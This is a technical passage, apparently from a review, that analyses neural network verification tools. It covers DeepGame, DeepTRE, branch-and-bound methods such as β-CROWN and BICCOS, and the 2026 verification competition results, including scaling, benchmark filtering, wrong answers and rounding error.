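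On one set of recurrent digit classifiers, DeepAgn's safe radius averaged 0.52. POPQORN, a one-sided method that does use the weights, certified an average of only 0.02, and an attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.84. DeepAgn's figure may be close to the true safe radius, but unlike POPQORN's, it is not proven.

The number of inputs also limits DeepAgn, whose running time grew exponentially with the number of pixels that could change. In the larger case studies, the tool varied seven of the 8,000 values in an audio clip and six pixels in images of words.

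If K is wrong, only the certified bounds become unreliable. For example, DeepGO reported that changing eight pixels in an image of a 9 could reduce a network's confidence in that label to 1.8%. This result doesn't depend on K because DeepGO had found an actual image with that score.

### DeepGame and the nearest adversarial example

Other tools search a fixed grid of inputs. DeepGame, from Wu and colleagues, searches for the maximum safe radius of an image, which is the distance to the nearest image that the network labels differently. Its grid consists of the images in which each pixel differs from the original by an integer multiple of a step size τ. The nearest misclassified image on the grid is a real adversarial example, so its distance from the original is an upper bound on the radius. A closer adversarial example may lie between the grid points.

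Wu and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the grid spacing τ and the Lipschitz constants, the grid's answer is too large by at most half the diagonal of a grid cell. For Euclidean distance and n inputs, half the diagonal is √n τ/2. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, so this is 14τ, or 1.4 if τ = 0.1.

The weak point is the condition, which implies that if the network classifies a grid image correctly, it also classifies everything within half a diagonal of that image correctly. Suppose the grid contains a misclassified image. It can be reached from the original image by changing one pixel by one step at a time, and somewhere on the way the label must change between two neighbouring grid images. These are only τ apart, much less than the half-diagonal of 14τ, so the condition fails. For Euclidean distance and four or more inputs, the condition can therefore hold only if the grid contains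 no adversarial example, in which case there is no distance to estimate. The contradiction does not arise if distance means the largest change to any pixel, because half the diagonal is then only τ/2.

We can still use a Lipschitz constant to prove that the area around each evaluated image is safe. Suppose the network gives the correct label a confidence of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.05, and each score has a Lipschitz constant of 10. The lead of 0.85 can shrink by at most 20 per unit of distance, so the label can't change within 0.85/20 = 0.0425 of that image.

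DeepGame treats the search of its grid as a game between two players. The first picks a group of pixels, and the second changes one pixel in that group by one step. To find the safe radius, the players cooperate to reach a misclassified image as close to the original as possible.

DeepGame computes the upper bound with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many partly random games and spends more time on moves that have worked well. Each game that ends in a misclassified image gives a valid upper bound, and DeepGame keeps the smallest.

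For the lower bound, DeepGame uses Admissible A*, an algorithm for finding shortest paths. The algorithm ranks grid images by their distance from the original plus an estimate of how much further the nearest misclassified image is. The estimate must never be too high, or the search might skip a shorter path. DeepGame uses the safe distance from the Lipschitz constants as its estimate. In the example above, that distance was 0.0425.

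In practice, the bounds stayed far apart. For an image of a handwritten 4, the upper bound fell to 2.84, while the lower bound rose only to 0.012. The true radius could be anywhere between the two, which differ by a factor of more than 200. Each step of the tree search took minutes, and the steps of A* grew from minutes to hours as the search went deeper.

Wu and colleagues also tested how the gap between the bounds depends on the number of pixels the search can change. They divided the same image into 10 groups of pixels and let the search change 2 groups at first and eventually all 10. With a fixed number of search steps, the gap widened as more pixels could change. The number of grid images grows exponentially with the number of these pixels, so more steps would have narrowed the gap only slowly.

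The bounds came closer together in another version of the game, in which the first player tries to prevent misclassification by choosing the group of pixels that is hardest to exploit. For a small photograph of a ship, the lower and upper bounds on the distance needed were 0.48 and 1.75 after three rounds.

DLV, an older tool by some of the same researchers, also relies on exhaustive search. It works through the network layer by layer and tries small changes to the values in each. The guarantee holds only if the steps are so small that no misclassified point lies undetected between them. DLV can run on large networks, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

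### DeepTRE and the number of changed pixels

DeepTRE, also known as L0-TRE, measures distance by counting changed pixels, however large each change is. In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) use it to find the fewest pixels that must change to alter a label.

DeepTRE first tries changing each pixel alone, then every pair, then every group of three. For each group, it tries a few values per pixel and records the lowest confidence in the correct label. If no single-pixel change alters the label, at least two pixels must change to alter it. For the upper bound, DeepTRE combines the most damaging changes until the label changes, then removes any that were unnecessary. It processes many images at once on a graphics card, which makes it much faster than DLV.

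The number of network runs depends mainly on group size. With four values per pixel, a 14 × 14 image needs 784 runs for single pixels, about 306,000 for pairs, 79 million for groups of three and about 15 billion for groups of four.

On a small digit classifier that reads such images, the gap between the bounds closed quickly for most of the 5,300 test images. For a difficult one, the search over single pixels found an adversarial example with 27 changes, which left a gap of 26, and searching pairs reduced the gap to 1. (Ruan, Wu and colleagues call 26 and 1 values of the "uncertainty radius", which they define as half the gap, but half the gap cannot be 26 when the upper bound is 27.) The estimate averaged 1.97 changed pixels over the test images after the first stage and 2.1 at the end. A larger classifier, with tens of thousands of hidden neurons, also had tight bounds for most of its 2,400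 test images.

These lower bounds are less certain than they look, partly because DeepTRE tries so few values. With a spacing of 0.25, a pixel value can be 0.125 away from the nearest one tried. If K = 4 for changes to that pixel, the confidence there could be 0.5 lower than the lowest confidence the search found. Ruan, Wu and colleagues include this error in their theory but do not report K for the networks they tested.

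DeepTRE also checks the label only for the change that reduces the correct label's confidence the most. With three or more labels, a change that reduces it less might still alter the label. Suppose the confidences start at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the first label is correct. One change gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so the first label still has the highest confidence. Another gives 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, so the second label now has the highest, although the first label's confidence fell less. DeepTRE would check only the first change and conclude that the image is safe. Checking the label at every grid input would fix this without extra runs of the network, because the tool has already evaluated them all.

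Ruan, Wu and colleagues applied DeepTRE to the ImageNet classifiers AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, including networks with millions of neurons. VGG-16 has about 13.6 million hidden neurons, based on the sum of its standard layer sizes.

For these classifiers, they searched only single-pixel changes. That search can prove at most that one change is not enough, so the bounds can meet only if the tool finds an adversarial example with one or two changes. On one test image, the tool found an example with two changes for AlexNet, which has fewer than a million hidden neurons, and the bounds met. For VGG-16, Ruan, Wu and colleagues report an upper bound of 15 on the same image, which leaves a gap of at least 13.

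Closing that gap would require searching larger groups of inputs. VGG-16 takes 150,528 numbers as input, which form about 11 billion pairs. Even with three values per number, searching all the pairs would take about 100 billion runs for a single image.

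## Converging bounds from splitting the neurons

DeepGO, DeepGame and DeepTRE all slow down sharply as more inputs are allowed to change. A verifier that splits neurons can handle changes to every pixel of an image at once, because it splits the problem into cases according to whether each unstable neuron is on or off. It searches these cases using branch and bound, a standard optimisation method that dates from 1960.

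### The search step by step

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe the search for a minimum. For a maximum, it runs as follows:

1. Compute a certified bound for the whole input region, for example with CROWN, and run an attack to get an attained bound.
2. Pick a case that is still open (at first, the whole problem) and a neuron that is unstable in it.
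3. Split the case in two. In one half the sum z entering the neuron is at most 0, so the neuron is off. In the other half z is at least 0, so the neuron is on.
4. Compute a certified bound for each half, and look there for a higher attained value.
5. Discard every case whose certified bound is no higher than the attained bound, because it cannot contain anything better.
6. Take the highest certified bound among the remaining cases as the new certified bound for the whole region. Stop if it is within the tolerance of the attained bound, and otherwise go back to step 2.

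If no case remains, the attained bound is the true maximum.

For the tent function f(x) = x - 2 ReLU(x - 0.5), CROWN's usual slope gives a certified bound of 1 and the earlier attack attained 0.45, a gap of 0.55. Splitting the only neuron leaves f(x) = x on one side and f(x) = 1 - x on the other. Both reach their maximum of 0.5 at x = 0.5, so the certified bound falls to 0.5. Running the network at that input raises the attained bound to 0.5 as well, which closes the gap after one split. (Bunel and colleagues find many of their attained values this way, by running the network at the solver's optimal input.) By comparison, cutting the input range into 128 pieces and using intervals left a gap of about 0.008.

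Most verifiers use the search to answer a yes-or-no question. To decide whether f(x) ≤ 0.6, a verifier discards every case with a certified bound of at most 0.6, and it stops with a counterexample if the network's output exceeds 0.6 on any input it tries. If the user stops the search early, the largest certified bound among the open cases is still a valid upper bound on f.

### Why the search ends

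Each split fixes one neuron for good, so a network with k unstable neurons has at most 2^k final cases. In a final case, the output and the conditions that define the case, such as x - 0.5 ≤ 0, are linear, so a linear program gives the exact maximum and an input that attains it.

This is a stronger guarantee than convergence alone. For max(x_1, x_2), splitting one neuron makes the triangle's bound exact, which no finite number of boxes can do.

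The guarantee requires the verifier to solve the final cases exactly, with all their conditions. Suppose it fixes the tent function's neuron as off but leaves out the condition that x must then be at most 0.5. It maximises f(x) = x over the whole range from 0 to 1 and gets 1, the same bound as before the split. There are no neurons left to split, so the search can't improve the bound.

A verifier that drops conditions can also fail to detect that a case contains no inputs. Two neurons that receive x - 0.7 and 0.3 - x can never both be on, since x would have to be at least 0.7 and at most 0.3. A verifier that considers each neuron separately will not detect this and may keep splitting the empty case.

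The argument is different for smooth activations such as the sigmoid, which has no straight segments, so cutting a neuron's range in two leaves a curve on both sides. Over a range of width w, the straight line between the ends of the curve misses it by at most about 0.012w². Halving the range reduces this limit to a quarter, but no finite number of cuts brings it to zero. The search can still reach any positive tolerance if it cuts every range finely enough and enforces the cuts when computing bounds. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier α,β-CROWN handles such functions with GenBaB, a method that extends branch and bound to general non-linear functions.

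### Splitting the inputs instead

Branch and bound also works if each split halves the range of one input. This is simpler because it never creates an empty case. The smaller range also tightens the bounds in every layer. Bunel and colleagues tested both kinds of split.

On 188 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, the paper's best method split inputs, using a fast, rough bound to predict which one was most worth halving. Within an hour it solved 98.4% of the properties, while Reluplex solved 79.3% in two hours. Reluplex used a slower linear programming solver, which accounts for some of the difference. Neuron splitting did about as well as input splitting on these networks when both used simple rules to choose the next split.

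It mattered more on two handwritten-digit classifiers with 784 input pixels each. Bunel and colleagues first tried all their methods on easy properties, with a limit of 100 seconds. The input-splitting method solved some of them but did much worse than a mixed-integer solver. Halving the range of one pixel usually changes the output bound very little, and testing every pixel before each split takes time.

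But splitting neurons was not enough either. Four tools that split neurons, including Reluplex, timed out on every easy property. The best method, BaBSR, combined bounds that take little compute with a good rule for choosing which neuron to split. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) also favors neuron splitting for networks with many inputs, because it works better on them.

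### Older solvers as special cases

In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) argued that the leading exact verifiers were already doing branch and bound under other names. Their main examples, Reluplex and Planet, are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logical case analysis with arithmetic.

Reluplex splits a neuron after repairing it too many times. Its certified bound comes from a relaxation that requires a neuron's output y to be at least 0, at least z and at most u, which is looser than the triangle. For max(x_1, x_2), it gives a bound of 2, compared with 1.5 for the triangle and a true maximum of 1. The repairs serve as the attack, since a set of values that satisfies every constraint is a counterexample.

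Planet fixes neurons as on or off one at a time and uses the triangle relaxation to rule out combinations early. It has no rule for choosing the most useful neuron, and it produces a counterexample only after fixing every neuron.

Mixed-integer solvers fit the description more directly because they use branch and bound internally, as Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. All these tools also have features that the basic search lacks. Mixed-integer solvers add inequalities to tighten their bounds, and Reluplex and Planet store combinations of splits that cannot lead to a counterexample.

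The comparison undermines the survey's division between exact and converging methods, because one program can be both. Reluplex returns only yes or no, so it never gives a gap between bounds. If the same kind of search keeps a numerical bound for each case, it becomes a converging method that the user can stop at any tolerance, and it is exact if it runs to the end. Huang and colleagues, however, treat exact methods as limited to small networks and converging methods as able to handle large ones.

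### Optimised slopes

Bunel and colleagues computed the certified bound for each case with a linear program. Each program took 0.17 seconds on a digit classifier with 1,226 neurons. It took more than two seconds on one with 4,804 neurons, so the verifier could examine at most 1,800 cases in an hour. They concluded that linear programs were the main bottleneck on large networks.

Bound propagation is much faster, but its bounds depend on the slope s of the lower line for each unstable neuron. α-CROWN improves these slopes by gradient descent. For the tent function, the certified bound is the larger of s and 1 - s. Starting from CROWN's slope of 1, five steps of 0.1 lower both the slope and the bound to 0.5. This bound is exact, so the verifier does not need to split any neurons. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting after any step.

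Adjusting the slopes does not improve the upper bound on max(x_1, x_2). Its ReLU has a positive coefficient, so the bound uses the upper line of the triangle, whose slope is fixed. Only a split or an additional inequality can bring the bound below 1.5.

### Multipliers for the split conditions

Ordinary bound propagation cannot use a condition such as x - 0.5 ≤ 0, so it would get stuck on the tent function after the split. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this by adding each condition to the bound with a multiplier β.

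In the off case, x - 0.5 is never positive. For any β of at least 0, the term -β(x - 0.5) is therefore never negative, and adding it cannot lower the function:

f(x) = x ≤ x - β(x - 0.5) = (1 - β)x + 0.5β.

The verifier can now drop the condition and maximise the right-hand side over the whole range from 0 to 1. With β = 0 the bound is 1, as before. With β = 0.5 it is 0.75, and with β = 1 it is 0.5, the exact answer. The on case works the same way, with the sign of the extra term reversed.

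The multipliers can also expose empty cases. Take the two neurons that would both be on only if x - 0.7 ≥ 0 and 0.3 - x ≥ 0. Adding both conditions with the same multiplier contributes

β(x - 0.7) + β(0.3 - x) = -0.4β.

As β grows, the upper bound falls without limit, so the verifier soon discards the case.

β-CROWN finds good multipliers and slopes together with a few gradient steps. Wang and colleagues prove that the best multipliers give the same bound as the linear program. A few steps may stop short of the best values, however, so a verifier that must settle every claim still has to solve a difficult final case to the end.

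They report that β-CROWN often gives better bounds than the linear programs that verifiers typically use. Those programs keep the ranges of the earlier neurons fixed, while β-CROWN can adjust them too. This does not break the convex relaxation barrier that Salman and colleagues found, because Salman and colleagues also solved linear programs for every neuron's range in their experiments.

### Many cases at once

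Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly. The cases in a basic branch-and-bound search are also independent, so a verifier can split each case in a batch and bound all the halves together. Linear programming solvers are hard to run this way.

On a standard set of problems with small colour photographs, Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programs. Part of that gain comes from using GPUs, which do not reduce the number of cases. If a processor handles 1,000 cases in the time one case used to take, the search can go about ten splits deeper, since 2^10 is 1,024.

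### Choosing the neuron

Choosing the right neuron to split can save more time than using a faster processor. In a network that computes max(x_1, x_2) plus a thousandth of max(x_3, x_4), splitting the first part's neuron lowers the certified bound by 0.5, while splitting the second part's lowers it by only 0.0005.

BaBSR, the method from Bunel and colleagues, estimates these improvements. The main part of its score is the neuron's weight in the output bound times

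-ul/(u - l),

which is the height of the triangle above the bend in the ReLU. For max(x_1, x_2), the sum entering the neuron ranges from l = -1 to u = 1, so the height is 0.5, exactly the error in the bound. One backward pass through the network provides the scores of all the neurons.

The estimate assumes that fixing one neuron does not affect the others. Bunel and colleagues built networks with strongly correlated neurons within a layer, so that fixing one could nearly fix several more, and BaBSR did badly on them. BaBSR also lost its lead over a mixed-integer solver on the hardest properties of the smaller digit classifier, perhaps because the estimates become unreliable after many splits.

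A later rule, filtered smart branching, takes the few neurons with the best scores, computes the actual bounds that would follow from splitting each, and picks the neuron that gives the best bounds. Researchers are still looking for better rules. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the choice of neuron, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) stresses that well-chosen splits make far more progress than poor ones.

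### Multi-neuron relaxations inside the search

The other way to reduce the number of cases is to tighten the bound on each one. MN-BaB, the verifier in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, does this during the search by enclosing several neurons in one joint region. It runs the optimisation for each case on a GPU. The paper reports gains of up to 28% in the share of inputs certified, including on networks more accurate than those in earlier work.

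Tighter bounds take longer to compute, so they help only if they reduce the number of cases enough to make up for the extra time. Zhou and colleagues compared MN-BaB with β-CROWN on four classifiers of small colour photographs. MN-BaB proved fewer images robust on all four, although it had 600 seconds per image and β-CROWN had 200. On one classifier, MN-BaB proved 42.5% of the images robust and averaged 68 seconds per image, while β-CROWN proved 45.5% and averaged five. Shmuel and Katz relax only a few neurons jointly to try to balance tightness and speed better.

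### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra inequality that excludes some points of the relaxation without excluding any real behaviour of the network. For example, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' cut y ≤ 1 - x_2 for the neuron in max(x_1, x_2) lowers the triangle's bound from 1.5 to 1.

GCP-CROWN lets bound propagation use any such inequality, with a multiplier for each one. It gets these cuts from a mixed-integer solver, which already generates them for its own search. But on the largest networks that Zhou and colleagues tested, the solver could not finish even the first linear program within 200 seconds, so it produced no cuts.

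BICCOS, Zhou and colleagues' own method, gets its cuts from the branch-and-bound search. Suppose the verifier has settled the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any remaining counterexample must have at least one of them on. If a_1 and a_3 are 1 when the neurons are on and 0 when they are off, then

a_1 + a_3 ≥ 1.

In general, if the verifier has settled a case with p neurons on and some others off, the cut is

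(sum of a over the "on" neurons) - (sum of a over the "off" neurons) ≤ p - 1.

Unlike ordinary cuts, these exclude combinations that may occur but that the verifier has already proven harmless. These cuts are therefore valid only for the claim the verifier is trying to prove.

Such a cut is useless in the search that produced it. If the search first split on neuron 1, every case on the other side of that split has a_1 = 1, so the inequality already holds there. BICCOS avoids this problem in two ways.

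First, it tries to shorten the cut by dropping the neurons whose splits improved the bound least and checking whether the remaining ones still settle the case. If fixing neuron 3 as off is enough by itself, the cut becomes a_3 = 1. This fixes neuron 3 throughout the search, even in cases where the verifier has not split it.

Second, BICCOS starts with several small searches that split different neurons first. A cut from one search can rule out new combinations in another. After a few rounds, BICCOS continues only the most developed search, but it keeps the cuts from all of them. It also explores cases with few splits first, because they give shorter cuts.

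### What BICCOS achieved

Zhou and colleagues ran BICCOS, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN on the same machine with one H100 GPU. The table shows the percentage of problems each method verified. The upper limit is the highest percentage any verifier could reach.

| Problems | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small network | 71.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
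| Colour photographs (CIFAR), larger network | 47.5% | 49.0% | 54.5% | 65.0% |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 59.5% | 59.5% | 62.5% | 84.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.5% | 67.0% | 70.0% | 78.5% |

On the digits, a simpler version of BICCOS, without the extra searches or the solver's cuts, reached the upper limit of 76.5%, leaving nothing undecided. In the second row, BICCOS reduced the undecided share from 17.5% to 10.5%.

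The improvement was smaller on the last two sets, which contain 200 problems each and use the large networks in the comparison. BICCOS verified 125 of the CIFAR-100 problems, six more than β-CROWN, and 43 remained undecided. Zhou and colleagues measure the size of these networks in parameters, not hidden neurons, and give a range of 14.4 to 31.6 million in the main text but 5.4 to over 30 million in the appendix.

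The cuts sometimes greatly reduced the search. On one CIFAR network, β-CROWN examined about 64,000 cases per problem on average, and BICCOS about 10,000. On another, BICCOS examined more cases than β-CROWN. Each average covers only the problems that method solved by branch and bound, so a method that solves harder problems can have a higher average. Zhou and colleagues put the time needed to find the cuts at 3 to 20 seconds on hard problems, plus 2 to 10 seconds for the extra searches.

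Ladner and colleagues list BICCOS among the components of the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN, along with optimised slopes, multipliers, GCP-CROWN and GenBaB. For smaller networks, that verifier can also use a mixed-integer solver with tight starting bounds from α-CROWN. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) saves the combinations of neuron states ruled out in one search and reuses them when verifying related properties.

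### Unstable neurons and the first bound

The number of unstable neurons limits how large the search can become, but the looseness of the first bound determines how much of that search the verifier must do. For example, a network that sums the larger number from each of 40 pairs of inputs, all between 0 and 1, has 40 unstable neurons and a true maximum of 40. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 for each pair, so the first certified bound is 60. Each split lowers the bound by 0.5 in both halves.

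| Claim | Splits needed in every case | Final cases |
|---|---|---|
| Output is at most 59 | 2 | 4 |
| Output is at most 55 | 10 | 1,024 |
| Output is at most 50 | 20 | about 1 million |
| Output is at most 40 | 40 | about 1.1 trillion |

All four claims are true and concern the same network and inputs. Adding the cut y ≤ 1 - x_2 for each pair would prove all four without any splits.

Bunel and colleagues similarly found in their experiments that properties that were true or false by a wide margin were easy to decide, while those with a narrow margin were much harder.

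The results for Tiny ImageNet suggest that a verifier can do very little splitting on a large network. BICCOS examined fewer than 900 cases on average for the problems it solved by branch and bound. A complete search of that size is only about nine splits deep, and the networks presumably have far more than nine unstable neurons for most images. The verifier therefore succeeded mainly where its first bound was already almost tight enough.

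Premise 3 of the survey's argument, that converging methods can work with very large networks, is thus partly right about branch and bound. The certified and attained bounds meet after finitely many splits on every ReLU network, even when every pixel may change. DeepGO's bounds cannot meet in practice in that case, because the computation required grows too quickly with the number of inputs. But the guarantee for branch and bound puts no useful limit on the running time, because 100 unstable neurons could produce 2^100 final cases. Whether a verifier can avoid most of them depends on the network's training, the size of the input region and the margin of the claim.

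## How large a network can be verified in 2026

The field's annual competition is the best public measure of what verifiers can do, because Ladner and colleagues run every tool themselves on cloud machines of equal cost. Most teams in 2026 chose a machine with 24 GB of GPU memory. Each problem consists of a network, an input region, a property and a time limit, often about 100 seconds.

Thirteen tools competed on the 3,373 problems of the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to another 1,182. As in 2025, the best tools used branch and bound with bound propagation on GPUs.

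That 94% is a poor guide to large networks. Almost a third of the problems come from a set called safeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 of these problems and 91% of the others, some of which involve even smaller networks.

### Parameters, inputs and difficulty

Ladner and colleagues measure networks in parameters and also list how many input values may vary. These are α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the problem sets:

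| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Proven | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone control | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
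| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of which problems are hard. PyRAT, which came third overall, proved none of the 68 true properties of the drone networks but 15 of the 18 properties of VGG-16, which has 500,000 times as many parameters. The input regions probably explain this difference. The drone properties cover a wide range of the drone's possible states, so they may leave many neurons unstable, while an image property usually covers small changes to a single picture.

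Having few inputs helps a lot. The image generators take five numbers, one for the distance to a vehicle and four for random variation, and α,β-CROWN decided 20 of the 21 problems even though the largest network has 68 million parameters. Another set has networks with up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero, and only two inputs. On that set SobolBox, which runs the network at sampled points and ignores its weights, gave the accepted answer to all 32 problems. (When SobolBox reports that a property holds, that is a confident guess, and its developer describes such answers as unsound.)

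No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which are hard for a different reason. Their neurons output only 1 or -1, so a tiny change in a neuron's incoming sum can flip its output.

In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove one property of 41 of the ACAS Xu networks. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN usually needed one to three seconds for a proof.

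Progress has been slower on the residual networks, which are image classifiers with shortcuts that carry values past some of their layers. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues' BICCOS proved 125 of 200 CIFAR-100 problems and 140 of 200 TinyImageNet problems. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, which now includes BICCOS, proved 127 and 139 on similar sets. It ran on a much weaker GPU, so the method may have improved by more than the change in totals. Still, a fifth of the CIFAR-100 problems remain undecided, on networks with under four million parameters.

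### How teams choose the problems

The teams that propose the problems filter them first, so none of these percentages is the share of ordinary images a verifier can handle.

For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. They kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the CIFAR-100 set, to catch tools that give false proofs. Tools would decide a larger share of problems on unfiltered images.

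For the vision transformers, the same team removed the images that were easy to verify and nearly all those with adversarial examples. They ran a 100-step attack from 1,000 starting points and dropped every image where it succeeded. The remaining properties are therefore mostly true, and the false ones have counterexamples that are very hard to find.

Another team made its problems harder by rewriting the networks. Their program, Relusplitter, turns stable neurons into unstable ones without changing what the network computes. For example, ReLU(x + 1) is always on when x is between 0 and 1, but one could replace it with

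ReLU(x - 0.5) - ReLU(0.5 - x) + 1.5,

which also equals x + 1 and has two unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN still decided all 120 problems in this set, as did Vibecheck, the tool that came second overall. NeuralSAT, in fourth place overall, decided 108.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 sets in the main track, including both sets of residual networks. Filtering out what CROWN can solve removes easy points for their tool, so these choices may favour it less than they seem to. Tuning is a bigger concern, because teams choose their tools' settings, often separately for each set, and someone with a new network may get worse results. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning as an aim for future competitions.

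### VGG-16

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is by far the largest network in the competition, with 138 million parameters and about 13.6 million hidden neurons. It is one of the few networks in verification research that fit the survey's phrase "multi-million hidden neurons".

The set contains 18 properties, each stating that VGG-16 keeps its label for an image when certain input values change. The number of values that may change ranges from those of a single pixel to all 150,528. Four tools proved at least one property:

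| Tool | Properties proven, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 18 |
| Vibecheck | 16 |
| PyRAT | 15 |
| NeuralSAT | 15 |

Five other tools, including nnenum, NNV and ACT, also entered this set but decided nothing.

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, so it must have proved at least one in which every input value may change at once. That is far more varying inputs than DeepGO and its relatives can handle. The totals do not show whether Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT missed the properties with the most varying inputs.

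This result supports only limited conclusions. Stanley Bak, who proposed the set, picked the pixels at random, and his description does not give the size of the allowed changes. This matters because nearly every network keeps its label if the changes are small enough. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 18 properties, so the set does not test whether a verifier can find a flaw in VGG-16.

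The totals also don't show how much splitting α,β-CROWN did. With small input changes, most of the 13.6 million neurons would be stable, and the first certified bound might have been enough. In that case, one-sided bound propagation succeeded without help from branch and bound. Either way, the survey's premise 1, that exact and one-sided methods are limited to a few thousand hidden neurons, is no longer true.

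Memory becomes a problem at this size. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard versions of interval propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN must keep the network's weights and the relaxation coefficients on one GPU. The coefficients can take far more memory than the weights. VGG-16's first two layers have 3,211,264 neurons each, so a full table relating every pair of neurons across the two layers would have about 10^13 entries and take 41 terabytes at four bytes per entry. In image networks, a verifier can avoid storing most of this table because each neuron in these layers depends on only a small patch of the previous layer, but fully connected layers don't allow this saving.

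Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore adapted α,β-CROWN to split these tables across several GPUs, with two techniques already used to train large models. This lets larger networks fit in memory, but it does not tighten the bounds or reduce the number of cases that branch and bound has to examine.

### Wrong answers

The competition penalises wrong answers heavily, but some tools still gave many of them:

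| Tool | Accepted answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

These counts include both false claims that a property holds and reported violations that lack a valid counterexample. Agate's developer attributes the tool's poor result to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples, so most of its 955 errors were probably of the second kind. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on safeNLP, and nnenum made 54 of its 58 there.

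α,β-CROWN's one error came from SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems into which its own team had planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. The true answer to that problem is still unknown. If α,β-CROWN had wrongly claimed a proof, the organisers could have penalised it only on the strength of another tool's valid counterexample, and that would have settled the answer. It therefore almost certainly submitted a counterexample that failed the check.

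The other results on SoundnessBench are mostly reassuring. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39. PyRAT found only seven, but it left the rest undecided and gave no false proofs. CORA proved the 14 properties that hold and gave no answer on the others, but NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers.

A tool with no recorded errors may still have made some. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but the organisers do not check proofs, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. This matters for a tool like Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It received no penalties, which is good evidence that it is reliable, but there are few other ways to judge it. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check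 them.

### Rounding errors

Some disagreements between tools come from rounding. Before 2026, the organisers allowed for rounding differences by accepting a counterexample even if it fell short of violating the specification by a small fixed amount. This meant they could accept a counterexample to a true claim. For example, the tent function never exceeds 0.5, so the claim that it stays below 0.50005 is true. But x = 0.5 falls short of violating that claim by only 0.00005, so the organisers could have accepted it as a counterexample while also accepting another tool's correct proof. Under the new rules, such a near miss can no longer count against a proof.

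The new rules don't remove the rounding. The usual number format on GPUs is 32-bit, which keeps about seven significant digits. In that format, 100,000,000 + 1 - 100,000,000 equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the first sum is rounded back to 100,000,000. If the computer subtracts 100,000,000 before adding the 1, the result is 1. Different processors and programs add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

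Rounding error can grow with the size of a layer. When a computer adds n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the standard worst-case estimate of the error is 0.00000006 × n times the sum of the products' absolute values. One layer of VGG-16 adds 25,088 products for each neuron, so the error could reach 0.15% of that sum. Real errors are usually far smaller because they partly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst case.

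A verifier can account for floating-point rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In 2025, PyRAT's developers described their tool as sound for floating-point arithmetic, without qualification, and entered it in the competition on a machine with no GPU (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, they limited the claim to CPUs and entered PyRAT on a machine with a GPU. The description by α,β-CROWN's developers lists both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic but doesn't claim that the tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic.

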